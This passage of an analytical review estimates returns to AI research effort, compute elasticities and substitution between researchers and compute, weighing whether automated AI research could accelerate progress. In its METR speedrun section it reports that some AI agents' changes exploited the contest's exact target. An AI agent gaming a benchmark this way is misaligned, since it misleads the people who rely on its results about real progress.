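| Image classification | 96 | 0.11–0.14 | 0.25–0.35 | 29–31% |
| Object detection | 40 | 0.25 | 0.32–0.35 | 41–44% |
| Both together | 136 | 0.15–0.18 | 0.28–0.30 | 34–37% |

The ranges come from fitting the model with and without a time trend. For both tasks together, the two elasticities add up to between 0.42 and 0.47, so doubling both inputs would speed up progress by 34 to 39 per cent.

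The last column reverses the cost-share argument to calculate what a cost-minimising laboratory should spend. In American universities, equipment and software take about 6 per cent of research spending in science and engineering, and about 15 per cent in physics and materials science. The study concludes that research with deep learning is far more capital-intensive. It calculates that if all American research became as capital-intensive as deep learning research, productivity would grow by 2.1 to 2.4 per cent a year, against an average of 1.2 per cent since 1948. Growth would be faster because an economy can accumulate computers faster than it can add scientists, and the extra growth pays for more computers.

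The study links its production function to scaling laws through the definition of A. If A is the odds of being right, the error rate is 1/(1 + A), or roughly 1/A once errors are rare. Now hold the researchers and their computing, X, fixed for some period. By the law of motion, A^β then rises in proportion to X^x multiplied by the time elapsed, where x is the elasticity to computing, provided that A has already grown far beyond its starting level. It follows that

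error ∝ X^(−x/β)

which is a power law between error and compute. The exponent is not x itself. With x at 0.15 to 0.18 and β at 0.5, the value that the study takes from earlier work on research in general, it is about 0.3 to 0.35.

The derivation is sound, but the elasticities probably do not measure idea production alone. The data include the compute each published model used, not the compute used to try out ideas. If a team trained a larger version of a known design, accuracy would rise and the study would count the gain as a contribution to technology, even though algorithmic efficiency had not changed. Comparing papers from the same year doesn't solve this problem, because every year includes both larger and smaller runs. The estimated elasticity with respect to compute is therefore partly the slope of the training function.

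The split between computing and people is also less certain than the table suggests. Human capital has no natural unit, as the study acknowledges, so the elasticity depends on the scale used to measure it. If true human capital were the square of the network's score, the pooled elasticity of 0.28 would halve, and the implied share of computing would rise from 34 to 51 per cent. That would be closer to the share MiniMax and Z.ai spend, but they also train a different kind of model, several years later. These objections make the exact share unreliable, but they don't overturn the finding that deep learning needs far more capital than a typical university department.

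### An elasticity from industry accounts

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* uses a different method to estimate the elasticity of research output with respect to computing. In the American industry that sells scientific research and development services, employees receive about 80 per cent of value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services). The study attributes the remaining 20 per cent to capital and, by the cost-share argument, sets the elasticity at 0.2. The same calculation for the whole American economy would give about 0.45.

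The study defines its inputs very broadly. Computing is the entire American stock of computers, measured in operations per second, and labour is everyone employed as a computer systems analyst or computer scientist. The study compares the predictions of its Cobb–Douglas function with AI papers, AI patents, benchmark scores and the ratings of chess programs. It fits only the starting level of each series, and the function explains between 66 and 93 per cent of the variation.

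That is weaker evidence than it seems, since any two series that grow steadily for decades will be closely correlated. Growth rates are a better test. Computing power doubled about every two years, and with an elasticity of 0.2 this alone would double output every ten years, which is how fast papers and patents grew. But labour has four times the weight of computing, so if the number of computer scientists also grew by just 3 per cent a year, output should have doubled in about seven and a half years. Papers and patents are mostly above the model's prediction in the early decades and below it in the last one, as they would be if the model grew too fast. Benchmark scores doubled every two and a half to three years, far faster than the model predicts. The study suggests this is because AI's share of all computing rose. Nvidia's revenue went from 3 per cent of American investment in computer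 equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the series for computing was wrong for the years that matter most.

The study gives reasons for caution about the similarity between its figure of 0.2 and the exponents of scaling laws, which it puts at 0.05 to 0.15. One reason is that 0.2 is an upper limit, because the share of value added that does not go to employees may also pay for inputs other than computing.

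Another difference between a single model and a whole field is that a laboratory repeating last year's training run gets the same loss, whereas a field repeating last year's research effort adds new ideas to its existing ones. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) links the scaling law to the production function for ideas by defining a system's performance as the growth rate of ideas and assuming that existing ideas don't affect it. This simplification is convenient in a model of competition between developers, but the loss in a scaling law is a level that a trained model reaches, not a growth rate.

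For language models, the exponent on compute ranges from 0.057 for total loss to about 1 for the time horizon. Exponents near 0.1 are therefore not special, and whether the scaling exponent resembles 0.2 depends on the performance measure chosen. Even if research and training followed the formulas of the computer-vision study exactly, the exponent on error would be x/β, which equals the research elasticity x only when β is 1.

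The spending of AI companies is a more direct test, because it applies the study's cost-share argument to the right industry. If the elasticity to computing were 0.2, a cost-minimising laboratory would spend four dollars on staff for every dollar on computing. MiniMax and Z.ai spend nearly three dollars on computing for every dollar on staff. Part of the gap arises because the industry statistics measure value added, which excludes bought-in services such as rented computing. OpenAI owned hardly any AI computing in 2024, and MiniMax rents everything it uses for research. Such a company could show almost no capital in the statistics while spending most of its research budget on computing.

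## Estimating the returns to research effort

The returns to research effort, r, attract most attention at one value. If AI systems did all the research and their number grew in proportion to A, research effort would also be proportional to A, and the law of motion would become

(1/A) dA/dt ∝ A^(λ−β)

Progress would then speed up as A rose if λ exceeded β (r > 1) and slow down if λ were below β (r < 1). Published estimates of r for AI fall on both sides of 1, partly because of the data and partly because analysts hold different things fixed.

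### The ratio of growth rates

On a steady path, where A and R both grow at constant rates, g_A equals r·g_R. The simplest estimate therefore divides one growth rate by the other:

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

This shortcut needs only two averages, but it can go badly wrong when a field is not on its steady path. Adding up the law of motion over time gives

A(t)^β = A(0)^β + βθ × (the sum of R^λ from 0 to t)

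and the starting level A(0) affects growth for a long time. Take a field in which λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so that r is 1.2. Effort grows by 10 per cent a year, but A starts out growing by 30 per cent a year because many easy discoveries remain. Over the first ten years, the ratio of growth rates is 2.2. It is 1.6 over the next ten, and even in the fourth decade it is still 1.3.

The ratio is instead too low when effort suddenly accelerates. Suppose effort in the same field has grown at 30 per cent a year for long enough to reach a steady path, and then begins to triple every year. Over the next three years, the ratio is 0.6, half the true value, because A has not yet caught up.

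Erdil and colleagues show that the shortcut also works when effort rises unevenly, provided λ is large, because the most recent effort then dominates the sum and the starting point soon stops mattering. When λ is small, earlier effort still contributes a lot to the sum, and the ratio can be misleading.

### Using more of the data

An analyst with a full series can estimate λ and β separately by taking logarithms of the law of motion:

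ln g_A = ln θ − β·ln A + λ·ln R

This is a linear regression. The analyst divides the history into short intervals and relates the growth of A in each one to the levels of A and R. The method requires frequent data, and A must rise in every interval because zero and negative growth rates have no logarithm. It therefore can't be used for American productivity, which fell between 1976 and 1983.

Separating λ from β also requires A and R to move somewhat independently. If the correlation between their logarithms is ρ, the effective number of observations is multiplied by 1 − ρ². For American productivity and the number of researchers, the correlation is 0.974, so 66 years of data provide only about as much information as three years of uncorrelated data.

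Maximum likelihood estimation also models randomness in research progress. The analyst assumes that A^β changes by a random amount in each period, with an average that depends on effort, and picks the exponents that make the observed history most probable. This method allows A to fall or jump, but it needs many observations and a realistic model of the randomness.

Bayesian estimation can work with a single growth rate. The analyst starts from a wide range of possible exponents and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Erdil and colleagues started from a range for r of 0.03 to 37.5 (this and the other Bayesian ranges below cover 90 per cent of the probability). With so little data, the answer depends partly on the starting range, and nobody can test whether the law of motion fits.

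### The Stockfish chess engine

The best software data come from Stockfish, a free chess program. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024. They treated a gain of about 99 points on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for chess players, as a doubling of efficiency, A. They measured research effort, R, by the number of tests completed each day on the project's shared testing platform, rather than by the number of contributors.

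Maximum likelihood gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83. The standard error of r was 0.15, which implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.1. A grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, a ratio of about 2.4.

With the fitted exponents, that growth in testing would sustain improvement of only about 19 per cent a year in the long run, so Stockfish was far from its steady path. The program also improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. This jump counts as ordinary growth in the ratio, but much of it can count as luck in the likelihood model.

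### Whether effort explains anything

Before trusting an estimate of r, an analyst should check that the measure of effort helps explain progress at all, by comparing the model with one in which λ is zero, so that A improves at a pace unrelated to R. Erdil and colleagues consider this a basic test for any measure of effort, and find that effort data often fail it.

Erdil and colleagues found that a model in which testing affects Stockfish's progress fits the data better than one in which it doesn't. If testing had no effect, an improvement in fit this large would arise by chance about 0.4 per cent of the time. When they fitted both models to the first 80 per cent of the data, the remaining data were about 16 times as probable under the model with an effect. This is a modest advantage given a decade of almost daily records. The results also don't establish the direction of causation, since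 contributors may run more tests when the project seems to be going well. Erdil and colleagues looked for something that changed the amount of testing without otherwise affecting progress, but found nothing suitable.

For American productivity, adding research effort to the model did not significantly improve its fit (p = 0.13). The estimate of λ from the series that Bloom and colleagues compiled was 1.33, with a standard error of more than 0.8. This doesn't show that research has no effect on productivity, because the data are consistent with a λ of 1 as well as zero. But anyone who quotes an r from these data must have other reasons to believe that the measured research caused the growth.

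Four other kinds of software had only one average growth rate each, so the test could not be run on them. Their estimates come from the Bayesian method, with the number of people publishing on each subject as the measure of effort.

| Software | Time for A to double | Ratio of growth rates | r, median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
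| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

In the reinforcement learning row, A measures how little practice a system needs rather than how little compute. The doubling time for SAT solvers is based on Moore's law, with its two-year doubling, and a remark in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

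The medians are close to the ratios in the first two rows, but this only weakly confirms them, because Erdil and colleagues chose starting assumptions under which steady exponential growth was the typical outcome. When growth is steady, the ratio is correct by definition.

### The case for returns above 1

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses these results to examine whether AI progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of computers. It defines r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. On a steady growth path, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as current effort, so this r is the same as before.

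Eth and Davidson consider the computer vision estimate, about 1.4, the most relevant of these. They also give a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms became 28 per cent more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, which gives an r of 4. They warn against relying on this figure.

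They then adjust for progress that training efficiency does not measure. Better post-training and faster ways of running a model multiply the gains from better training, and could as much as double r. New capabilities that do not show up as efficiency might double it again. Their best guess is that r is about 1 to 4, so on this evidence it probably exceeds 1.

But computing power grew throughout the period the data covers. Forethought lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware is held constant. It still considers accelerating progress "at least decently likely", though not certain.

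The adjustments affect this result more than the data do, and all of them are judgement calls. Raising g_A to account for post-training also requires a matching adjustment to research effort, g_R. If the number of people working on post-training grew faster than the number of researchers already counted, g_R should rise too, and r would increase by less than Forethought assumes.

### Putting compute into the calculation

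Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill responded to this debate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an article for Epoch AI. They first repeated the Bayesian calculation, measuring effort by the number of published papers, and added language models. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates for the three fields of AI they covered were between 1.2 and 1.9. Language models had the highest central estimate, with a range of 1.1 to 3.2.

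Papers are a poor measure of research that consists largely of training models, so Ho and Whitfill also used OpenAI's staff and compute between 2022 and 2025. They put growth in A at 1.1 a year, in compute at 1.3 and in staff at 0.85. These are logarithmic rates, equivalent to increases of 3.0-fold, 3.7-fold and 2.3-fold. From OpenAI's spending, they set the weight of compute in research effort at about two thirds. Counting both inputs gives

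r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

If staff were the only input, r would be 1.1/0.85, or 1.3.

Neither figure applies to a laboratory whose AI workforce grows while its experimental compute stays fixed. If labour and compute combine in Cobb–Douglas form, one per cent more labour then raises research effort by only a third of a per cent, so the effective return to labour is a third of 0.96, or 0.32. The 1.3 is also a return to labour, but it includes everything the additional computers helped researchers discover.

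Dividing by three brings all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1, including those based on papers, although the top of the range for language models would still be slightly above 1. Researchers disagree about how far labour can make up for missing compute, and a production function other than Cobb–Douglas could give a very different answer.

The growth rate of A is just as uncertain. Keeping Ho and Whitfill's figures for the inputs and using other estimates of algorithmic progress gives the following values:

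| Growth in A per year | r if only staff count | r with staff and compute | Return to labour with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (pre-training, Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| 2.7-fold (pre-training, Ho and colleagues) | 1.17 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 3-fold (used by Ho and Whitfill) | 1.29 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 6-fold (Epoch's capabilities index) | 2.11 | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| 10-fold (whole development process, Anson Ho) | 2.71 | 2.00 | 0.67 |

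The third column has values on both sides of 1, so we cannot tell from these data whether r exceeds 1 when both inputs grow. The values in the last column are more consistent. With a compute weight of two thirds, A would have to grow more than 30-fold a year for the return to labour alone to reach 1.

The evidence for the weight on compute is thin. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which puts compute at 59 per cent of the two combined. Counting pay in shares and using a broader definition of research raises this to about 75 per cent. As compute's share rises over that range, the return to labour with compute fixed falls from 0.40 to 0.23.

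The calculation also assumes a steady path. If OpenAI's research effort began to grow faster after it released ChatGPT in late 2022, the ratio would understate r, as in the example of the field whose effort suddenly began tripling. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that algorithmic progress may also have sped up with reasoning models.

OpenAI also uses ideas from outside the company. Effort in universities has probably grown more slowly, so including it would reduce g_R and raise r. The paper mentions that outside ideas may be less useful if they do not work at the scale of the largest models, which is a reason to leave university effort out.

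### Inputs that grew together

Better statistics cannot fully solve these problems, because staff, experimental compute, training compute and algorithms all grew together. An r of 1.3 for staff fits OpenAI's figures if researchers produced all of the growth in A, and an r of 0.85 for compute fits equally well if experiments produced all of it. Any mixture of the two also fits equally well.

These explanations are equivalent for the past, but they imply different returns to labour in a future where AI labour multiplies and experimental compute stops growing. The return would remain 1.3 if only staff matter and would be zero if only experiments matter. Using spending shares to choose a mixture of the two requires assuming that laboratories know what their inputs are worth. More years of the same steady growth would not help to distinguish the explanations. Progress can also increase inputs,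 since companies that make fast progress find it easier to raise money for staff and chips.

Scaling laws solve one part of this problem by measuring the direct effect of a larger training run, which analysts can then remove. Suppose a laboratory triples its training compute, and its next model's performance implies a ninefold rise in effective compute. The larger training run accounts for a factor of three, so A has also tripled.

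The laboratory also used its new computers to run more and larger experiments, and some of the threefold rise in A may have come from ideas that it could not have found or tested without them. A scaling law does not measure this indirect effect, because every training run used to fit it follows a recipe that researchers had already discovered.

The subtraction is still incomplete if algorithms save more compute in larger runs. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a developer who trains ever larger transformers without discovering anything appears to gain 63 per cent a year in efficiency relative to an older design. If scale alone accounted for that much of Ho and Whitfill's growth in A, the logarithmic growth due to research would be 0.61 a year instead of 1.1, and r would fall from 0.96 to 0.53.

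Research on individual inventions suggests that the indirect effect is important. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Forethought raises the related possibility that researchers made the easiest discoveries at each new scale as soon as they had enough compute to work there. If so, researchers with fixed hardware couldn't reach new scales, and ideas would become harder to find more quickly than in the past.

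Forethought also gives counterarguments. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same computers. Researchers may also learn enough from small experiments. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. This shows that researchers can use small runs to predict how a chosen recipe will perform at scale, but it is weaker evidence that they can use them to identify the best recipe among many. Forethought's later *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models cognitive labour and experimental compute as separate inputs and holds compute constant.

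Ho and Whitfill propose breaking the correlation with an experiment in which a laboratory gives researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compares how much they improve the algorithms. This would measure the indirect effect, at least over short projects. Ho and Whitfill warn that testing whether the improvements work at the largest scale would take as much compute as a leading developer's training run, which few organisations can afford.

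### Signs of an unreliable estimate

An implausible exponent is a reason to doubt an estimate of r, even when r itself looks reasonable. Chan and colleagues report that λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01 across the three fields that Ho and Whitfill studied with paper counts. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although crowding should make progress less than twice as fast. One possible reason is that compute grew alongside the number of papers, so the estimated effect of researchers includes the effect of compute. Ho and Whitfill attribute the odd exponents to a shortage of data and hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable.

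A narrow interval may come from an assumption rather than from the data. When Erdil and colleagues repeatedly resampled the American productivity data, their estimate of r was 0.245, with a standard error of 17.4. After they discarded the 6 resamples out of 100 in which λ was negative, the standard error fell to 0.056. Excluding negative values is sensible, since more research should not slow progress, but a reader who saw only the smaller standard error would think the data were far more informative than they are.

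The result should also hold under other reasonable choices of input and statistical model. In the methods that Erdil and colleagues compare, the analyst must decide whether research done at the same time shares the same luck or each unit of effort has its own. This choice substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r.

It is also a warning sign when an analyst applies an r estimated for one quantity to a different one. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency, but existing estimates for AI use training efficiency. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the two have similar returns. They also use the range of 1.2 to 1.9 to illustrate how fast progress could accelerate with fixed compute, assuming no other bottleneck emerges. Ho and Whitfill's own correction for fixed compute would reduce that range to about 0.4 to 0.6.

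## Testing whether researchers can replace experimental compute

In a Cobb–Douglas function, a laboratory that never buys another chip can still raise its research effort without limit by adding researchers, whether people or AI systems. Economists who doubt this use a more general formula in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, can take other values:

R = [w·X^ρ + (1 − w)·H^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

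X is experimental compute and H is the number of researchers of either kind, both measured relative to today's level, so each starts at 1. The weight w is today's elasticity of research effort with respect to compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. When σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. When it is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort no matter how many researchers there are.

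### How the ceiling arises

For example, σ could be 0.83, which makes ρ −0.2, with each input given a weight of one half. If the number of researchers rises tenfold while compute stays fixed, H^ρ falls from 1 to 0.63. The average of the two terms is then 0.815, so research effort rises to 0.815^(−5), or 2.8 times today's level. As H keeps growing, its term shrinks towards zero and the average towards 0.5, so effort can never exceed 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's level.

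| Researchers relative to today (compute fixed) | Effort if σ = 0.71 | Effort if σ = 0.83 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| 1 million | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

Tom Davidson discusses the ceiling of 32 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Taken literally, that ceiling means that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up AI software progress only about 30-fold. Epoch AI had argued for a tighter limit, using a σ of 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 study of American manufacturing, which Davidson converts into a ceiling of about 6-fold. He says economists' estimates for various industries imply ceilings between about 2-fold and 100-fold.

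The weight w changes the ceiling a great deal, although Davidson considers it less important than σ. At a σ of 0.83, the ceiling drops from 32 to 7.6 if compute has a weight of two thirds, which is roughly what OpenAI's spending implies. Crowding among researchers lowers the gain further. If λ is 0.6, a 32-fold rise in effort makes progress only 8 times as fast, and the pace then declines as ideas get harder to find.

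### Doubts about the formula at extremes

The results in the table differ by less than a factor of two with ten times the researchers, but by a factor of about 45,000 with a million times as many. Davidson points out that economists often estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. Such data can hardly distinguish between the table's columns, and nobody has tested the formula over several orders of magnitude.

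Davidson also expects substitution to become easier with time. Estimates over longer periods tend to give a higher σ, which Jones attributes to people inventing production methods that suit the new mix of inputs. A factory might need decades for this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. In principle, they could even do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, which would be absurdly inefficient but shows that a strict ceiling can't hold in the limit.

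The formula counts researchers but ignores how clever or fast they are. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Their median guess was sixfold. Eight guesses are weak evidence about the size of the effect, but leaving out quality is still a flaw, because AIs that do research would improve in quality as well as in number.

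The Forethought note's most direct argument about σ is Davidson's judgement that a ceiling below tenfold is implausible, which he reached after asking AI researchers what they would do with abundant labour. They could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failing runs early and optimise every part of the system. He adds that AI has several routes to progress, and compute would have to block all of them. He settles on a σ between 0.83 and 1 and says the choice within this range matters little until the labour supply has grown more than a thousandfold. The table doesn't quite support this, because the results for the two values already differ by a factor of three at a thousandfold.

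Davidson also questions whether compute is the right input, since better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Sceptics reply that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs. Davidson answers that training runs grew faster than the supply of chips over the past decade, so the world could run fewer of these experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This counts against a σ near zero. It does not count against a compute shortage having slowed progress moderately, since rapid growth in the number of researchers could have offset the effect.

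### Four laboratories and two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from what AI companies bought as prices changed. A laboratory that minimises its costs chooses its inputs so that

ln(X/H) = constant + σ · ln(wage/price of compute)

If compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, the laboratory uses more of it per researcher, and σ measures how strongly it responds. When σ is 1, the increase in use offsets the fall in price, so the split of spending between compute and staff stays the same.

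The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. There are 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the stated years add up to only 25. Staff numbers come from a business database and include everyone on the payroll. Wages come from the accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI where these exist, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. For the price of compute, Whitfill and Wu used the rental price per operation of the chips each company was probably using.

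They fitted the equation twice, once with experimental compute as the input and once with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. They define that number as a constant times X/T, the ratio of experimental compute to training compute.

| Data used | σ with compute as the input (standard error) | σ with frontier experiments as the input (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
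| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

A σ of 2.58 means that researchers and compute can easily replace each other. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without running more experiments would not increase research output.

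The same data on prices and purchases can give opposite answers, depending on whether the input is compute or frontier experiments. Suppose wages stay level while compute becomes 10 times cheaper, and laboratories come to use 100 times as much compute per researcher. Since 100 is 10², σ is 2. Now suppose that the largest training runs grew 1,000-fold over the same years. An experiment at a fixed fraction of their size needs 1,000 times as much compute and costs 100 times as much as before, and laboratories can run only a tenth as many per researcher. A hundredfold rise in price has therefore reduced use only tenfold, so σ is 0.5.

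The two answers have opposite implications for AI systems that take over research on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions under which progress would keep accelerating:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for sustained acceleration |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − w) × r above 1 |
| σ below 1 | β below 0 |

The last condition is that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. If so, even a constant number of human researchers would produce accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

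Neither estimate is reliable enough to decide between these cases, mainly because Whitfill and Wu did not observe experimental compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company and year. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a change over time would bias both. The estimate for frontier experiments would be affected most, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of these experiments never changed.

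The fixed ratio also weakens a comparison between the two versions. When Whitfill and Wu add training compute to the regression, σ falls from 2.58 to about zero, and they reason that it should have stayed the same if compute were the right input. But they calculated experimental compute as a third of training compute, so the added variable is already part of what the regression explains. Adding it could reduce σ even if compute were the right input.

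Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices differently gives 0.89, which is on the other side of the dividing line. Standard errors that allow for similarities within each company are also hard to trust with only four companies. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Whether small experiments are enough

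The choice between compute and frontier experiments depends on how large an experiment must be to show whether an idea works. Whitfill and Wu represent this with an extrapolation factor. If a run with a thousandth of the frontier's compute is as informative as a full-size one, the factor is 1,000, and the same chips can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments.

They treat the factor as a constant, so it affects neither σ nor the conditions for acceleration. But if researchers learn to extrapolate from ever smaller runs, a fixed stock of chips can run more and more experiments. In the example with a ceiling of 32, a tenfold improvement in the factor would raise the ceiling to 320. A reliable scaling law is one way to achieve this, because it lets researchers compare two recipes by fitting curves to small models, without training either at full size. Better-designed experiments would then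 partly substitute for additional compute.

Lourie and colleagues obtained an accurate scaling law from very small models, but they had to tune the models heavily because good hyperparameter settings are rarer at small scale. The share of random settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss was 7.9 per cent at 4 million parameters and 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

This much tuning is feasible because compute grows with the square of model size when data grows in proportion. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. Lourie and colleagues used the method to test whether a transformer should rescale its internal signals before or after each layer's calculation, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. They trained about 1,500 models, which by these ratios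 took less compute than five runs with a billion parameters each. Most of that compute went to checking the result at 134 million parameters.

Rescaling before the layer was easier to tune and worked better across the sizes tested, in line with current practice. Beyond those sizes, the prediction depends on whether the two designs are assumed to have the same irreducible loss. If they are, rescaling before the layer stays ahead, but otherwise the fitted curves eventually favour rescaling after it. Independent samples of 128 runs each gave curves that agreed near the data but implied very different irreducible losses. Lourie and colleagues therefore advise against choosing a design by extrapolating its final loss.

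This supports a fairly large extrapolation factor for comparing architectures, but the test was easier than the problem a laboratory faces. The right answer was already known, and the largest models were tiny by today's standards. The method doesn't cover research on training data, because loss no longer reliably indicates capability when the data changes. Small tests can also understate the benefits of inventions that help more at larger scales.

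### People and AI agents in a training contest

At least one invention from a small public experiment has also worked at large scale. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a language model of 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. In an April note, METR (2026) counted 77 records, which cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026. The third record introduced an optimiser called Muon, which developers later used in far larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Most of the gain came from more routine changes, such as adopting a new software library. METR attributes only about 1.5-fold of the 31-fold speed-up to deep ideas and breakthroughs.

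In July, METR (2026) used the contest to compare human researchers with AI agents, systems that work through a task on their own. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which a human and the agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the human only with a budget below that horizon.

To estimate the human labour involved, METR interviewed two prolific contestants. They recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together gained 9.8 per cent, or about 14 hours for each 1 per cent. METR also had a language model estimate the hours spent on every record from its code and discussion, then raised these estimates by 58 per cent because the model had underestimated the hours for the six known cases. This gave about 16 hours per 1 per cent for recent records. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

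The effort needed for further speedups stayed roughly constant as training time halved from three minutes to one and a half. This means β in the law of motion was close to zero over that range, though METR doubts that it would stay there. The estimate also leaves out much of the time contestants spent thinking. One contestant estimated that he spent about 500 hours on background work over the year, while METR's total for all contestants since May 2024 is 1,650 hours.

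METR then ran six agents, each based on a different model, starting from a record of March 2026. Each agent had up to five days, $10,000 and continuous access to 32 chips. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR tested them again. The other four agents had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 ranked highest, with a speed-up of about 1.5 per cent, while GPT-5.5 had a speed-up of about 1 per cent and a horizon of $2,300. With the newer models, each doubling of spending added roughly the same improvement, so the gain per dollar kept falling, and people became better value once spending reached the low thousands of dollars. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50 to 60 per cent of the two best agents' speed-up, partly because some changes exploited the exact target.

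The horizons depend heavily on the estimate for humans. If people needed $1,000 for each 1 per cent, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400.

People and agents used very different mixtures of inputs. The two contestants had each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 in total on chips for all their records, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the agents' costs in most runs. This difference is only weak evidence that thought and experiments can easily replace each other, because METR thinks its set-up encouraged wasteful experiments. The agents' mixture therefore doesn't show how much compute they needed. A training run in the contest also takes less than two minutes, whereas METR notes that the effect of a pre-training change on a leading model may become clear only after millions of dollars of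 compute. The contest therefore can't show how badly a shortage of compute would slow research on such changes.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why an agent might lead at first and then fall behind. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, while a robot is cheaper but reaches only the low ones. Let q be the share within the robot's reach, M_H and M_A the money spent on humans and agents, and h and a the rates at which each finds apples. The share still on the tree is

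q·e^(−h·M_H − a·M_A) + (1 − q)·e^(−h·M_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second the high ones, which only people can reach.

Suppose that 30 per cent of the apples are low and that, for each $1,000 spent, the rate is 1 for the agent and 0.1 for the human. After $1,000, the agent has picked 19 per cent of the apples and the human 10 per cent. At about $3,400, the expenditure horizon, both have picked 29 per cent. Spending another $3,400 on the agent adds less than one percentage point, while spending it on the human adds about 21. So even if one run of an agent matches the output of one person, two runs don't match the output of two people.

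A sensible laboratory would switch back to people well before the horizon, once another dollar spent on human labour achieves as much as another dollar spent on the agent. In this example, that happens after the laboratory has spent about $1,350 on the agent. By then the agent has picked 22 per cent of the apples, which would have cost about $2,500 in human labour.

The model conflicts with an assumption behind most estimates of research effort, which add people and AI systems into a single quantity R and describe the state of the technology by A alone. In the model, an agent may be able to improve one algorithm much more than another with the same A, depending on whether people or agents did the earlier work. Each new generation of agents can improve algorithms further than the last, which produces a one-time jump before progress returns to the human pace. Cunningham and Shetty think total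 progress would still look smooth, because new models arrive often and human discoveries give agents more to work on.

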